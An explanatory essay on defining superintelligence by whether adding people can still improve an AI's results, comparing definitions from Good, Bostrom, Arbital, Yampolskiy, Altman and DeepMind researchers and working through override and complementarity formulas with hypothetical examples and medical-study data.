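# Defining superintelligence by whether people can still improve the result

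## What does it mean to define superintelligence by what people can still add?

Researchers roughly agree that superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive work, but they disagree about where it begins. Most compare the AI with people and call it superintelligent once it outperforms them by enough. Others take an AI that can already do a task, add a person or a large group of people, and see whether the result gets better. They call the AI superintelligent once people can no longer improve its results in practically any kind of work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a group of researchers at Google DeepMind have both proposed definitions of this kind. The idea draws on chess, where a person working with a computer program could once beat the program alone.

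The meaning of "superintelligence" is unsettled. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for everything that existing law calls artificial intelligence, a category broad enough to include spam filters, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Six days earlier, two members of Congress had unveiled a bill to ban "superintelligence" in something like the older sense. The bill covers AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

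### The older definitions and their gaps

The comparison goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good wanted the definition for an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The exact threshold hardly matters here, because the argument applies to any machine well past it.

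In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include getting on with people and being wise as well as doing creative work in science. He left open whether it would run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious.

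Neither definition would help two people who disagreed about whether a particular AI is superintelligent. The first problem is whom the AI has to beat. Good compares it with any one man, and Bostrom with the best individual brains. Bostrom considered groups only as possible superintelligences, not as the standard an AI must beat. He argued that companies and the scientific community do not qualify because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Yet an AI could outclass every living physicist and still know less physics than the whole profession. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, an online essay on AI policy, sets this higher bar, reserving the word "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms collective human expertise. The essay also makes the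 more basic objection that people differ so much at any given kind of work that there is no "human level" to be above.

The range of tasks is just as loose. Good wrote "all", while Bostrom wrote "practically every", which allows an AI to be weak in some fields. Bostrom's wording doesn't specify how many, or whether they can include an important one, such as judging what other people will tolerate.

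The required margin over people is also unclear, because "far" and "much" are not quantities. Small changes of wording can change the requirement a lot. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, adapted Good's definition to describe a merely intelligent machine and required only that it be "on a par with" people in many, if not all, of their intellectual activities, which replaced a wide lead with a tie. In some tasks, no lead is possible. Two careful tic-tac-toe players who follow the rules always draw, however intelligent they are. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, deals with such cases by requiring an AI to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better.

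The last gap in defining superintelligence by comparison with humans is that Good and Bostrom do not specify which tools the clever human may use. Pencil and paper are surely allowed, but it is unclear whether a calculator, a search engine or last year's AI would be. Each tool raises the human score, and with it the threshold for superintelligence. The most generous rule would allow every available tool, including the AI under test. The test would then compare the AI with a person using a copy of that same AI, and would show only whether the person makes any difference. On this view, definition by comparison becomes definition by contribution once the tools are unrestricted.

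There was reason from the start to think that a person might improve the machine's result. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good said that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people had the advantage in imagination. Two partners with different strengths can do better together than either could alone, even when one is much stronger overall.

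### What makes a definition operational

A definition is operational if it includes a procedure for deciding whether something meets it. Defining "tall" as "over 190 centimetres without shoes" makes it operational, because two people who disagree about whether someone is tall can then settle it with a tape measure.

An operational definition may be easy to apply and still measure the wrong thing. Keep the Future Human recounts a report, based on leaked documents, that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually taken to mean AI that matches people in all areas) as AI that brings in $100 billion for OpenAI. An accountant could check whether an AI had met that definition, but the sum is a poor measure of what the AI can do. A company might reach it by selling a modest product to many customers, or miss it with an extraordinary product that a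 court had ordered off the market.

An operational definition based on a test cannot provide certainty, because a test measures performance on a sample of tasks, with some error. Fox studies whether it is logically possible to prove, from a description of an arbitrary machine, that the machine has a given trait, such as being intelligent or staying under control. Such a proof is a far higher standard than anyone applies to a pupil or a surgeon.

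A definition by contribution at least outlines a test, which Good's and Bostrom's definitions do not. The test compares what the AI produces alone with what the AI and some people produce together on the same work. The threshold is zero improvement from adding people, so it doesn't depend on words like "far". The definition therefore closes two of the four gaps, margin and tools, but somebody still has to choose the people and the tasks.

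### Three conditions and one subtraction

To fill in the outline, an experimenter needs three conditions. The first is the person alone, who does the task without the AI. The second is the AI alone, which gets no human input after someone has set the task. The third is the human-AI team: one or more people work on the task with the AI, under stated rules about who decides what. Write V for the average score on a fixed set of tasks, with higher scores better. The human contribution, C, is then

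C = V(team) − V(AI alone).

The person's contribution, C, is the team's result minus the AI's result alone, and it can be positive, zero or negative. The comparison is fair only if both use the same AI in the same way. If the team can run the AI ten times and pick the best answer, while the AI alone gets one run, some of C comes from the nine extra runs rather than the person.

The formula leaves out the person's solo score, and most of the difference between the two kinds of definition follows from that omission.

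Suppose an AI and a person separately take the same 100-question exam. The AI gets 90 right and the person gets 70, including 5 of the 10 that the AI misses. They then take the exam as a team. The AI proposes an answer to each question, and the person either accepts it or replaces it with her own, which is called an override. She corrects those 5 mistakes, but she also replaces one correct answer with a wrong one she is confident in. The team scores 90 + 5 − 1 = 94, so her contribution is +4, even though she scores 20 points lower than the AI when working alone.

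In the second case, her knowledge stays the same and only her judgment of when to step in changes. She makes the same 5 corrections but spoils 8 right answers, so the team scores 90 + 5 − 8 = 87 and her contribution is −3. When a test is marked right or wrong and the person can only accept or override each answer, C always equals mistakes corrected minus right answers spoiled. Her contribution depends on recognizing when she knows better, which is a separate skill from knowing the subject.

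The table sets these two cases beside two others in which the AI is weaker than the person.

| Case | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Human contribution | AI better than the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few bad overrides | 70 | 90 | 94 | +4 | Yes |
| Many bad overrides | 70 | 90 | 87 | −3 | Yes |
| Weaker AI, person corrects it well | 70 | 60 | 78 | +18 | No |
| Weaker AI, person accepts every answer | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 | No |

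"Better than people" and "people add nothing" are therefore different thresholds, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. The case that matters most for superintelligence is in the first row, where the AI has surpassed the person but the person still improves the result. The last row shows how the test can mislead, since the person adds nothing there because they approved everything a poor AI produced. A contribution of zero is evidence that people have nothing to add only if the working arrangement, meaning the rules for combining the team members' judgments, gave them a real chance to help.

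If the AI improves while the person's score stays at 70, it crosses the first threshold when its own score passes 70. It crosses the second when she no longer corrects more answers than she spoils. The scores alone don't determine how much later that happens. If any attentive adult would spot the AI's remaining mistakes, the second threshold may come much later. But if those mistakes are on questions she can't answer either, she may have nothing to add soon after the AI overtakes her.

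Arbital's scale of AI ability shows the gap between outperforming people and leaving them nothing to add. Its "weakly superhuman" AI beats all people most of the time and most people all of the time, so the best people still win sometimes, and on those occasions they might have something to add. At the top of the scale, the entry treats the two thresholds as nearly the same. A superintelligence may be unable to give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but a human should not be able to say in advance that its estimate will be 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since it will have already thought of that. This is plausible for an AI with an enormous lead over people, but we can't infer that it holds for an AI with a moderate lead, and any real system would have to pass through that stage first.

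The scoring scale also limits what C can show. On an exam with a maximum of 100, C cannot exceed 100 − V(AI alone), so if the AI scores 99 alone, a human partner can add at most one point, whether that person is a novice or the best in the world. In tic-tac-toe, a C of zero shows that people cannot improve the result, because the AI already plays perfectly, but on an easy exam it may only mean that the questions were too easy to show what the person could add. Much of the work people care about, such as writing a good law or planning a research programme, has no known top score, and for such work the test has to use tasks hard enough that the AI visibly falls short.

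### Quality, cost and employment

So far, "people add nothing" has meant that they do not improve the quality of the result, which is what C measures. The phrase has two other common meanings, and an AI can satisfy one of the three without the others.

A person may improve the result but not be worth the money or the wait. Suppose an AI drafts a contract in a minute for $1 and the draft scores 90, and a lawyer can raise the score to 94 for $800 and a day's delay. Someone renting out a parking space will use the AI's draft, while someone buying a company will pay for the lawyer. The lawyer's contribution is +4 in both cases, so when people stop being worth their cost depends on the stakes and on wages as well as on the AI. Delay counts as a cost if a late result is merely inconvenient. If lateness ruins the result, as in steering a vehicle away from a collision, speed belongs in V, and a wise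 but slow person may make a negative contribution.

Definitions differ on whether people must be unable to improve a superintelligence's work, and this is not always clear from the wording. Keep the Future Human allows a superintelligence to outdo people in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures", so an AI might qualify largely by being fast, even if a patient expert could still improve everything it produced. The same essay describes full AGI as working with "no needed help or oversight", but an AI that needs no help can still benefit from it, as the AI that scores 90 on the exam does.

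Of the three measures, employment is the least closely tied to what people can add. A hospital may keep a doctor whose contribution is zero because the law requires a signature or patients want to talk to a person, while an editor whose contribution is +4 may be dismissed because readers will not pay for the four points. Even an AI that was better than people at everything would not necessarily put them all out of work. If computing power were scarce, its owners would use it where its advantage was worth most and hire people for the rest. Those people would work in place of the AI rather than alongside it, so C would not measure their work.

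## Which definitions use this test, and how do they differ?

Four works place a threshold for AI at or close to the point where people can add nothing. In the online reference work Arbital, the threshold serves as a premise for arguments about AI safety. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted to rebut the idea that people could keep up with AI by merging with it. Sam Altman wanted a successor to "AGI", a term he considered badly defined, and researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to describe what might come after human-level AI. The four definitions differ slightly in wording, so an AI could pass one of these tests and fail another.

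### Advice that no longer helps

The earliest of the four is probably Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, whose latest example dates from 2017. It uses an eight-level scale to rank an AI's ability in one domain, such as chess, relative to the people who build or operate the AI.

| Rung | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators can't | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
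| Infrahuman | The AI is clearly weaker but has some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | The AI wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | The AI does as well as exceptionally competent people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | The AI always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
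| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing to the AI's competence | Chess programs in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | The AI is better by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways that shock people | Speed at arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | The AI is perfect, and nothing could do better | Checkers programs in 2007 |

One entry defines an AI as "efficient" in a domain when "human advice contributes no marginal improvement to the AI's competence". In chess, it puts about ten years between programs that always beat people and programs that people could no longer help, although its 2016 date is a rough guess that needs a citation. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, makes the same distinction, describing a "superhuman phase" in chess followed by engines too good for people to contribute to.

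The rungs don't always come in this order. A perfect tic-tac-toe program is optimal, and therefore efficient, without being superhuman, because people can play perfectly too. More surprisingly, an AI can be strongly superhuman without being efficient. A program might win 999 games out of 1,000 against the world's best players, with moves that none of them understand, and lose the remaining game by walking into a trap that any master can see. A master sitting beside the program could have saved that game by pointing out the trap, even without understanding the program's best moves. People could therefore still improve the program's results, though only slightly.

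Arbital uses "efficient" to test predictions about what an AI will do. Suppose someone predicts that an AI managing a pension fund will leave the money in an account that pays 1 per cent when an equally safe account pays 4 per cent. If the AI is efficient at investing, the prediction must be wrong, because the person could not improve the AI's results by pointing out the better account. The inference fails for an AI that is only superhuman, because it might beat every fund manager over a decade and still miss this account.

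How hard the test is to pass depends on who gives the advice. Arbital judges an AI relative to its own operators or programmers, so a chess program could pass if the amateurs who wrote it couldn't improve its play, even if a grandmaster could. To define superintelligence, the test would need to use the best advisers available.

The wording also makes the person an adviser, who need not have the final say. In the earlier exam example, the person spoiled more answers than she corrected, but this lowered the score only because she could override the AI. If she only advised, and the AI could tell her good suggestions from her bad ones, her 5 corrections would raise its score from 90 to 95. The AI would then not be efficient, even though it scores higher alone than the team does when she makes the decisions.

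Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, arrived at a similar threshold by deduction. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. People don't meet this condition. In an example he takes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a device scrambles the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve in a fixed random order, and the child never learns to see as well as other people do. A general AI could learn everything that people can learn and more. Adding human-level intelligence to it would therefore contribute nothing, just as the even numbers add nothing to a list of all whole numbers.

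Yampolskiy made this argument against proposals to merge humanity with machines. He wrote that the human in a "cyborg agent" would become a "useless bottleneck" as the AI advanced, and would eventually lose control, openly or in effect.

The deduction has a gap because it concerns what an AI could learn, while a team's result depends on what its members already know and get right. The AI in the exam example may be able to learn the answers it got wrong, but until it does, a person who knows them can help. Yampolskiy also treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, so his claim applies only to an AI that has already reached the far end of the scale, and it can't be used to tell when a real system gets there.

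Calling people a "bottleneck" is a stronger claim than saying they have "nothing to add", because it implies that their involvement hurts the outcome. That is easy to accept when speed matters and a person has to approve every step. It is less obvious when only quality counts, because a person who is free to accept the AI's answer need not make it worse.

### Better than a person who has AI to help

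Altman proposed his definition in December 2025 in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published it as *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (2025). Hiner's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* reports that Altman called AGI "very under-defined". He suggested that everyone agree that AGI had gone "whooshing by", and he offered a "candidate definition" of the next milestone, superintelligence. As quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, a superintelligence would be better at serving as US president, leading a major company or heading a very large laboratory than any person could be, "even with the assistance of AI".

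Altman's three jobs cover much less than Good's "all the intellectual activities" or Bostrom's "practically every field". He may have meant them to represent the hardest work people do, since each draws on many skills. Taken literally, though, his definition would include an AI that ran countries well but translated poetry badly. It is also doubtful whether anyone could score a president's performance.

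"Any person" is also hard to interpret, because a president works through thousands of officials. If the AI president keeps those officials, people contribute a great deal to its results, but if it has to manage without them, it is competing against an entire organization led by one person.

Only some later versions include the part about AI assistance. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman predicted that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me", as Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune. He did not mention executives using AI.

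In April, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas for spreading the benefits of advanced AI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI to assist them. This definition keeps the AI assistance from the earlier one but omits the three jobs. Goldman (2026), covering the same document for Fortune, described superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform "the smartest humans" and did not mention assistance.

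That omission can decide whether an AI qualifies, and so can the choice of assistant. In a hypothetical planning task, judges score each plan out of 100. Working alone, the best human planner scores 60, last year's AI scores 70, and a new AI scores 90. The planner scores 82 with last year's AI and 93 with a copy of the new one.

| AI that helps the planner | Planner's score | New AI alone | Does the new AI do better? |
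|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 | Yes |
| Last year's AI | 82 | 90 | Yes |
| A copy of the new AI | 93 | 90 | No |

Every row tests the same new AI. It passes easily if the planner works without AI, as in Goldman's shortened version. Under Altman's version, it passes if the planner has last year's AI and fails if the planner has the new AI.

Altman didn't specify which AI the person gets. The most natural reading is probably whatever AI people can use at the time, but then the result depends on when the test is run and how good competing AIs are. A company's unreleased AI could count as a superintelligence in March and stop counting as one in June just because the company put it on sale, since the planner could then buy access and score 93. A company far ahead of its rivals would also pass more easily than one that built the same AI in a close race.

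### The same AI with and without people

In *From AGI to ASI*, DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) considered a test that avoids this problem by having people work with the AI being tested. The paper examines how AI might keep developing after it reaches roughly the ability of a typical person, and uses ASI (artificial superintelligence) to mean the stage well beyond that. In a remark on definitions, it suggests that one could define ASI as a system that performs "virtually identically" alone and together with a large group of humans. It calls this the "human obsolescence" definition.

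This definition requires the human contribution to be close to zero when the team includes a large group of people. The new AI in the planning example fails because it scores 90 alone and 93 with the planner. Selling it or keeping it secret doesn't change that result.

An AI can also pass the obsolescence test and fail Altman's. Suppose the new AI scores 90 on the planning task, a rival company's AI scores 91, and no number of people can improve either score. A planner who uses the rival AI and accepts everything it proposes will score 91 and beat the new AI. The new AI therefore fails Altman's test if the planner may use the rival AI. It still passes the obsolescence test, at least on this task, because people add nothing to its result.

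Even when the assistant is a copy of the AI under test, the two definitions differ on what happens if the AI alone and the assisted person do equally well. Altman's wording requires the AI alone to do a better job, so V(AI alone) must be greater than V(team), and the human contribution must be negative for everyone who might take part. But a person who accepts every answer ties with the AI, so on a strict reading, no AI could pass as long as one such person existed. Changing "a better job" to "at least as good a job" would fix this and bring Altman's test close to DeepMind's, with one person instead of a large group.

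A large group is more likely than one person to be able to improve an AI's work. Suppose an AI writes a long engineering report with 20 mistakes, each of which takes a different specialist to spot. One reader can correct at most one mistake, but a group that includes all 20 specialists can correct them all if its members can agree on which corrections to accept.

The definition also depends on how the tester combines results from different tasks. Genewein and colleagues refer to a "general intelligence score", and their model for it is a measure that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had published in 2007. Its formula is

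score = Σ 2^(−K) × V.

The sum runs over every task that a computer could simulate. V is the expected result on one task, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the full sum. Genewein and colleagues use it to make sense of intelligence as a continuum, not as a literal measure, and they don't need to fix an exact point on that continuum where ASI begins.

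An average of this kind can hide a large human contribution. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted tasks, and people improve the AI's score by 40 points on 10 of them and make no difference to the rest. The average rises by 0.4 points, so a tester might well call the two scores virtually identical, even though those 10 tasks could include designing vaccines. If people also lowered the score by 10 points on 40 other tasks, the average would not change. Arbital's term "efficient" avoids this problem because it applies to one domain at a time. If people can improve an AI's vaccine designs, the AI is not efficient at designing vaccines.

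Yampolskiy argued that if someone combined the separate AI systems of 2020 into one agent, it would outperform any individual person on average across all possible problems, though it might not outperform humanity as a whole, "seen as a single agent". His example shows how far averages can depart from ordinary judgment. It also shows that the result can depend on whether the AI has to beat one person or everyone together.

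### Experts with the tools of 2010

Genewein and colleagues mention the obsolescence definition only as an alternative. Their preferred threshold compares AI with people, as the older definitions do, but it specifies which people, with which tools and for how long.

Genewein and colleagues wanted to deal with a moving baseline. As technology and education improve, so do people's results, and it gets harder for an AI to do better than people. At the extreme, no AI could ever exceed human performance, because people could always build a superintelligence, give it the task and count the result as their own. Genewein and colleagues regard this as clearly against the spirit of the term.

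They fix the baseline by asking the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and accumulated culture, such as textbooks, available in 2010. An ASI would have to reliably outperform such groups on virtually all tasks of interest to people, and in less time "by a factor of 10 or more". For example, 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have to do better within a year.

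A group of that size is comparable to a specialized research field or a large corporation. The AI has to beat the best the group could do, so if one brilliant mathematician would do better without her 29,999 colleagues, the AI has to beat what she would do alone. Comparing AI with a group answers one of the objections to Good's and Bostrom's definitions, which compared it only with individuals.

Because the date is fixed, the experts have fast computers and search engines but no modern language models, and this will still be true in 2040. The limits on the group's size and time also matter, because without them the group could start by building better tools. Genewein and colleagues judge that the group would not have enough resources to build an ASI first and then let it do the task.

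The 2010 date makes the test harder to pass in some fields than in others. Chess programs could beat any human player by then, so at chess the AI has to outperform experts who have a superhuman engine. Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so Go experts would have to rely mainly on their own skill. A different date would change which fields are hard to pass, and there is no special reason to prefer 2010.

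Nobody can hold this contest either, because it would require tens of thousands of experts willing to do without anything invented since 2010. A problem that a whole field has tried to solve for many years is a partial substitute, because it shows what people failed to do with the tools they had.

Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, among AI's recent achievements. It shows that when an outside force acts on the fluid, a solution can "blow up" in finite time, meaning that some quantity in it becomes infinite. Mathematicians had studied such questions for far longer than the ten years in the definition, though in much smaller numbers than it specifies. Results like this suggest that AI can already beat something close to the expert baseline on particular problems, but the definition requires this on virtually all tasks.

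The authors think the obsolescence definition sets the bar higher, "potentially quite a bit higher", because people may be able to use AI to amplify their own abilities long after AI has overtaken them. Suppose the experts of 2010 would score 60 on some task, an AI scores 90 alone, and the AI scores 96 when today's experts work with it. If this pattern held across nearly all tasks and the AI was fast enough, it would be an ASI by the preferred threshold but would fail the obsolescence test, because experts could still improve its score by 6 points.

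The opposite result, in which people add nothing to the AI, is much harder to get. If the experts could outscore the AI without its help, they could join the team, ignore the AI and beat its score by doing the work themselves. So if people add nothing to an AI, it must be at least as good as they are. This reasoning assumes that the people on the team have as much time and skill as the experts of 2010, and that they are free to ignore the AI.

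An AI that is only as good as the experts doesn't meet the preferred threshold, which also requires a clear lead and a tenfold gain in speed. An AI that matched the experts exactly, mistakes included, and took the full ten years might gain nothing from their help. It would then pass the obsolescence test but not meet the preferred threshold for ASI. Such an AI is hard to imagine across nearly all human work, so the authors' ranking of the two bars is reasonable in practice, though it doesn't hold in every conceivable case.

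Genewein and colleagues worried that the obsolescence definition would make readers overlook that people would still have to use an ASI to produce results that people find worthwhile. They did not reject the definition for being too demanding.

The table compares the four definitions and DeepMind's preferred threshold.

| Definition | Comparison | Tools people may use | Domains | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
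| Arbital's "efficient" | AI with and without advice from its operators | Not specified | One at a time | Advice brings no improvement |
| Yampolskiy's "useless bottleneck" | AI with and without a human merged into it | The AI itself | Everything that any agent can learn | The human adds nothing and holds the AI back |
| Altman's candidate definition | AI against any one person | AI, but not specified which | Three top jobs | The AI does a better job |
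| DeepMind's human obsolescence | AI with and without a large group of people | The AI itself; others not specified | All tasks, averaged | Virtually no difference |
| DeepMind's preferred threshold | AI against tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years | The technology of 2010 | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better, in a tenth of the time or less |

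## How can adding a person lower performance if the person is free to defer?

A person can always tie with an AI by accepting all its answers, which is why no AI could pass a strict reading of Altman's definition. The best possible human-AI team is therefore never worse than the AI alone. Yet in the earlier exam example, the person who changed too many right answers to wrong ones lowered the score by 3 points, although she was free to accept all the AI's answers.

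People have argued about this puzzle in the comments on *Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 forum post from the ACS research group. The post divides progress in a field into three periods: first people outperform AI, then human-AI teams outperform both, and finally AI overtakes people, whose contribution becomes "negligible to negative". Chess is one of its examples of the last period. A commenter objected that a player with an engine cannot do worse than the engine alone, since the player could always play the engine's move. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes a related point that a person who is less accurate than the AI can improve her results by always following its advice, but then it is unclear why she should be involved at all.

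According to another comment on the post, adding a person shouldn't in principle make a system worse, but this holds only in "a very idealized case". If the person's advice is worse than the AI's 99.9 per cent of the time, the team has to recognize the other 0.1 per cent, which may be hard. Over 1,000 decisions, she would have the better answer once. Suppose she recognizes that case but also wrongly thinks her answer is better in 1 per cent of the others, or about ten. If she overrides the AI all eleven times, she corrects one mistake and replaces ten right answers with wrong ones, so the team ends up 0.9 percentage points below the AI alone.

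### Best possible use and actual use

The deferral argument is about the best working arrangement anyone could devise, while an experiment measures the one that people actually use. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate the two mathematically. In their model, a person has some information of her own and receives a recommendation from an AI. An ideal decision-maker would weigh both perfectly, so extra information could never hurt her, because she could always ignore it. A real one may weigh them badly. Amin and colleagues use this to work out what a person gains from an AI, but the same subtraction works when a person joins an AI:

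C = (what an ideal partner would add) − (what the actual partner loses by combining the answers badly).

The first term is never negative, but C is negative whenever the second term is larger than the first. Hardly anyone is an ideal partner, because that would require knowing how reliable the AI is, how reliable they are themselves, and when they and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

DeepMind's human-obsolescence definition avoids this puzzle because an AI passes if adding a person makes no difference to performance. But it is unclear whether the definition refers to the best possible human-AI team or to actual teams. An AI matches the best possible team when people know nothing useful that it lacks. It can also match an actual team when people do know something useful but lose as much through bad overrides as they gain through good ones.

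### The override formula

When a person can only accept or replace the AI's answers, three numbers determine her contribution. Let f be the fraction of answers she overrides. Let q be the fraction of those cases in which her answer is right, and a the fraction in which the AI's original answer was right. The team and the AI alone score the same on every answer she accepts, so the whole difference comes from the overrides:

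C = f × q − f × a = f(q − a).

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 replies to customers and a manager rewrites 100 of them, so f is 10 per cent. Inspectors then mark every reply as acceptable or not, including the 100 originals she replaced. They accept 60 of her replies, so q is 60 per cent. If 40 of the originals were acceptable, there are now 20 more acceptable replies, and C = 10% × (60% − 40%) = +2 percentage points. If 80 of the originals were acceptable, C = 10% × (60% − 80%) = −2 percentage points. Her own replies are equally good in both cases, but in the second, most of the replies she rewrote were already acceptable.

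In this example q and a can add up to more than 100 per cent, because a reply and its replacement can both be acceptable. If each question has a single right answer, they can't both be right, so a person who is right in more than half of her overrides always helps. On yes-or-no questions, she helps only if she is right in more than half of them. With more options, she can help even if she is right less often. For example, if she is right in 30 per cent of her overrides, the AI was right in 20 per cent and both were wrong in the rest, she still improves the result.

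The formula uses the AI's accuracy in the cases where the person steps in, not its overall accuracy. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time may be right in only 20 per cent of the cases a specialist picks out, perhaps because she knows which hospital scanner produces blurred images.

The AI's overall accuracy does limit how low a can be. An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers. If a person overrides 100 of those answers, at least 90 of them were right, so a is at least 90 per cent. With one right answer per question, q is then at most 10 per cent, and the team scores at least 8 points below the AI. As an AI improves, a person who keeps overriding it at the same rate will eventually make the team worse than the AI alone, even if her own judgment hasn't got worse.

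### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts AI answers she should have rejected, and under-reliance when she rejects answers she should have accepted. A person who accepts every answer contributes zero, so over-reliance can cancel her contribution but can't make it negative. The team does worse than the AI alone on a test of this kind only if she under-relies on it, replacing right answers with wrong ones. When the AI is the weaker partner, though, over-reliance can lower the team's score below what she would have scored alone.

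Researchers can count both errors in medical studies that record the clinician's first diagnosis, the AI's diagnosis, and the clinician's final decision after seeing it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven such studies. The counts provide all the numbers the override formula needs, as two of the studies show.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Overrides (f) | Clinician right (q) | AI right (a) | Human contribution |
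|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 29% | 45% | 55% | −3 points |
| Videos of colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 15% | 74% | 26% | +7 points |

In four of the seven studies, including the one on knee scans, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all four the team did worse than the AI alone. These clinicians trusted the AI too little, and the team would have done better if they had deferred more often. By Campagner and colleagues' own count, clinicians in the knee study kept a wrong diagnosis 238 times when the AI was right, and abandoned a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. The other three studies show the same imbalance. Campagner and colleagues nevertheless suggest the opposite explanation, which they call a "dominance trap": people rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting it.

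### When a weaker judge still helps

The person in the exam example could improve the AI's results despite being less accurate. Researchers use the term complementarity for a team doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) works out when this is possible. In its main example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and an algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient record, and on each type the error in the doctor's final grade is a weighted average of her own error and the algorithm's.

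| Scenario | Doctor's error (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm's error (type 1, type 2) | Weight on the doctor (type 1, type 2) | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor trusts the wrong party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Doctor trusts the right party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same trust, but strengths differ more | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

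Only the last team beats the algorithm's 0.5. The doctor's average error is the same in all three rows, and so is the algorithm's.

Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case. It is also impossible if the person always gives her own judgment the same weight, because she has to rely on it most where the AI is weak compared with her. When the AI is better on average, their general condition for complementarity is that the sum of p × w × (AI's error − person's error) over all types of case must be positive, where p is how common the type is and w is the weight on the person's judgment. If w can only be 0 or 1, the person either accepts or overrides the AI's answer in each case, and the sum becomes f(q − a). The person can help even if both parties find the same cases hard. For example, both may find blurred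 images harder than sharp ones, and she can still help if she is much better than the AI on the sharp ones.

A second judge can add more when the two judges make different errors. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and several image-recognition programs sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. A statistical model combined their answers, which came closer to making the best possible use of both than a person deciding by instinct would. At the lowest level of distortion, the correlation between a person's and a program's scores was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two programs.

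In their model, each judge has a strength, which measures how clearly the right label stands out from the wrong ones in that judge's confidence scores. Write h for the person's strength, m for the machine's and ρ for the correlation between them. If the two are equally noisy, the strength r of the best combination is given by

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²),

which can be rearranged as

r² = m² + (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²).

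The term added to m² is a square, so the best combination is never weaker than the machine alone. The term is zero only when h = ρm, for example when the person's evidence is part of the machine's. If the machine has a strength of 2 and the person 1.8, the best combination has a strength of 2.28 when the correlation between their errors is 0.4, but only 2 when it is 0.9. With the same machine, a much weaker person, of strength 1, would bring the combined strength to 2.24 if her errors were unrelated to the machine's.

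Steyvers and colleagues also asked whether a second machine would be a better partner than a person. A mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which it did only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. This is a harder test than beating one machine. If the money for a person could pay for a second AI, the human contribution should be measured by comparing the mixed pair with two AIs. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* made a similar point about chess, that extra hardware could probably make up for the missing human.

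Their theoretical analysis assumes that the team knows how accurate its members are and how closely their errors are related. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studies teams that lack this knowledge, and treats the uncertainty as one reason why theoretical gains are hard to achieve in practice.

### Information the AI lacks

The simplest reason a person and an AI make different errors is that the person has information the AI lacks. In a classic example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

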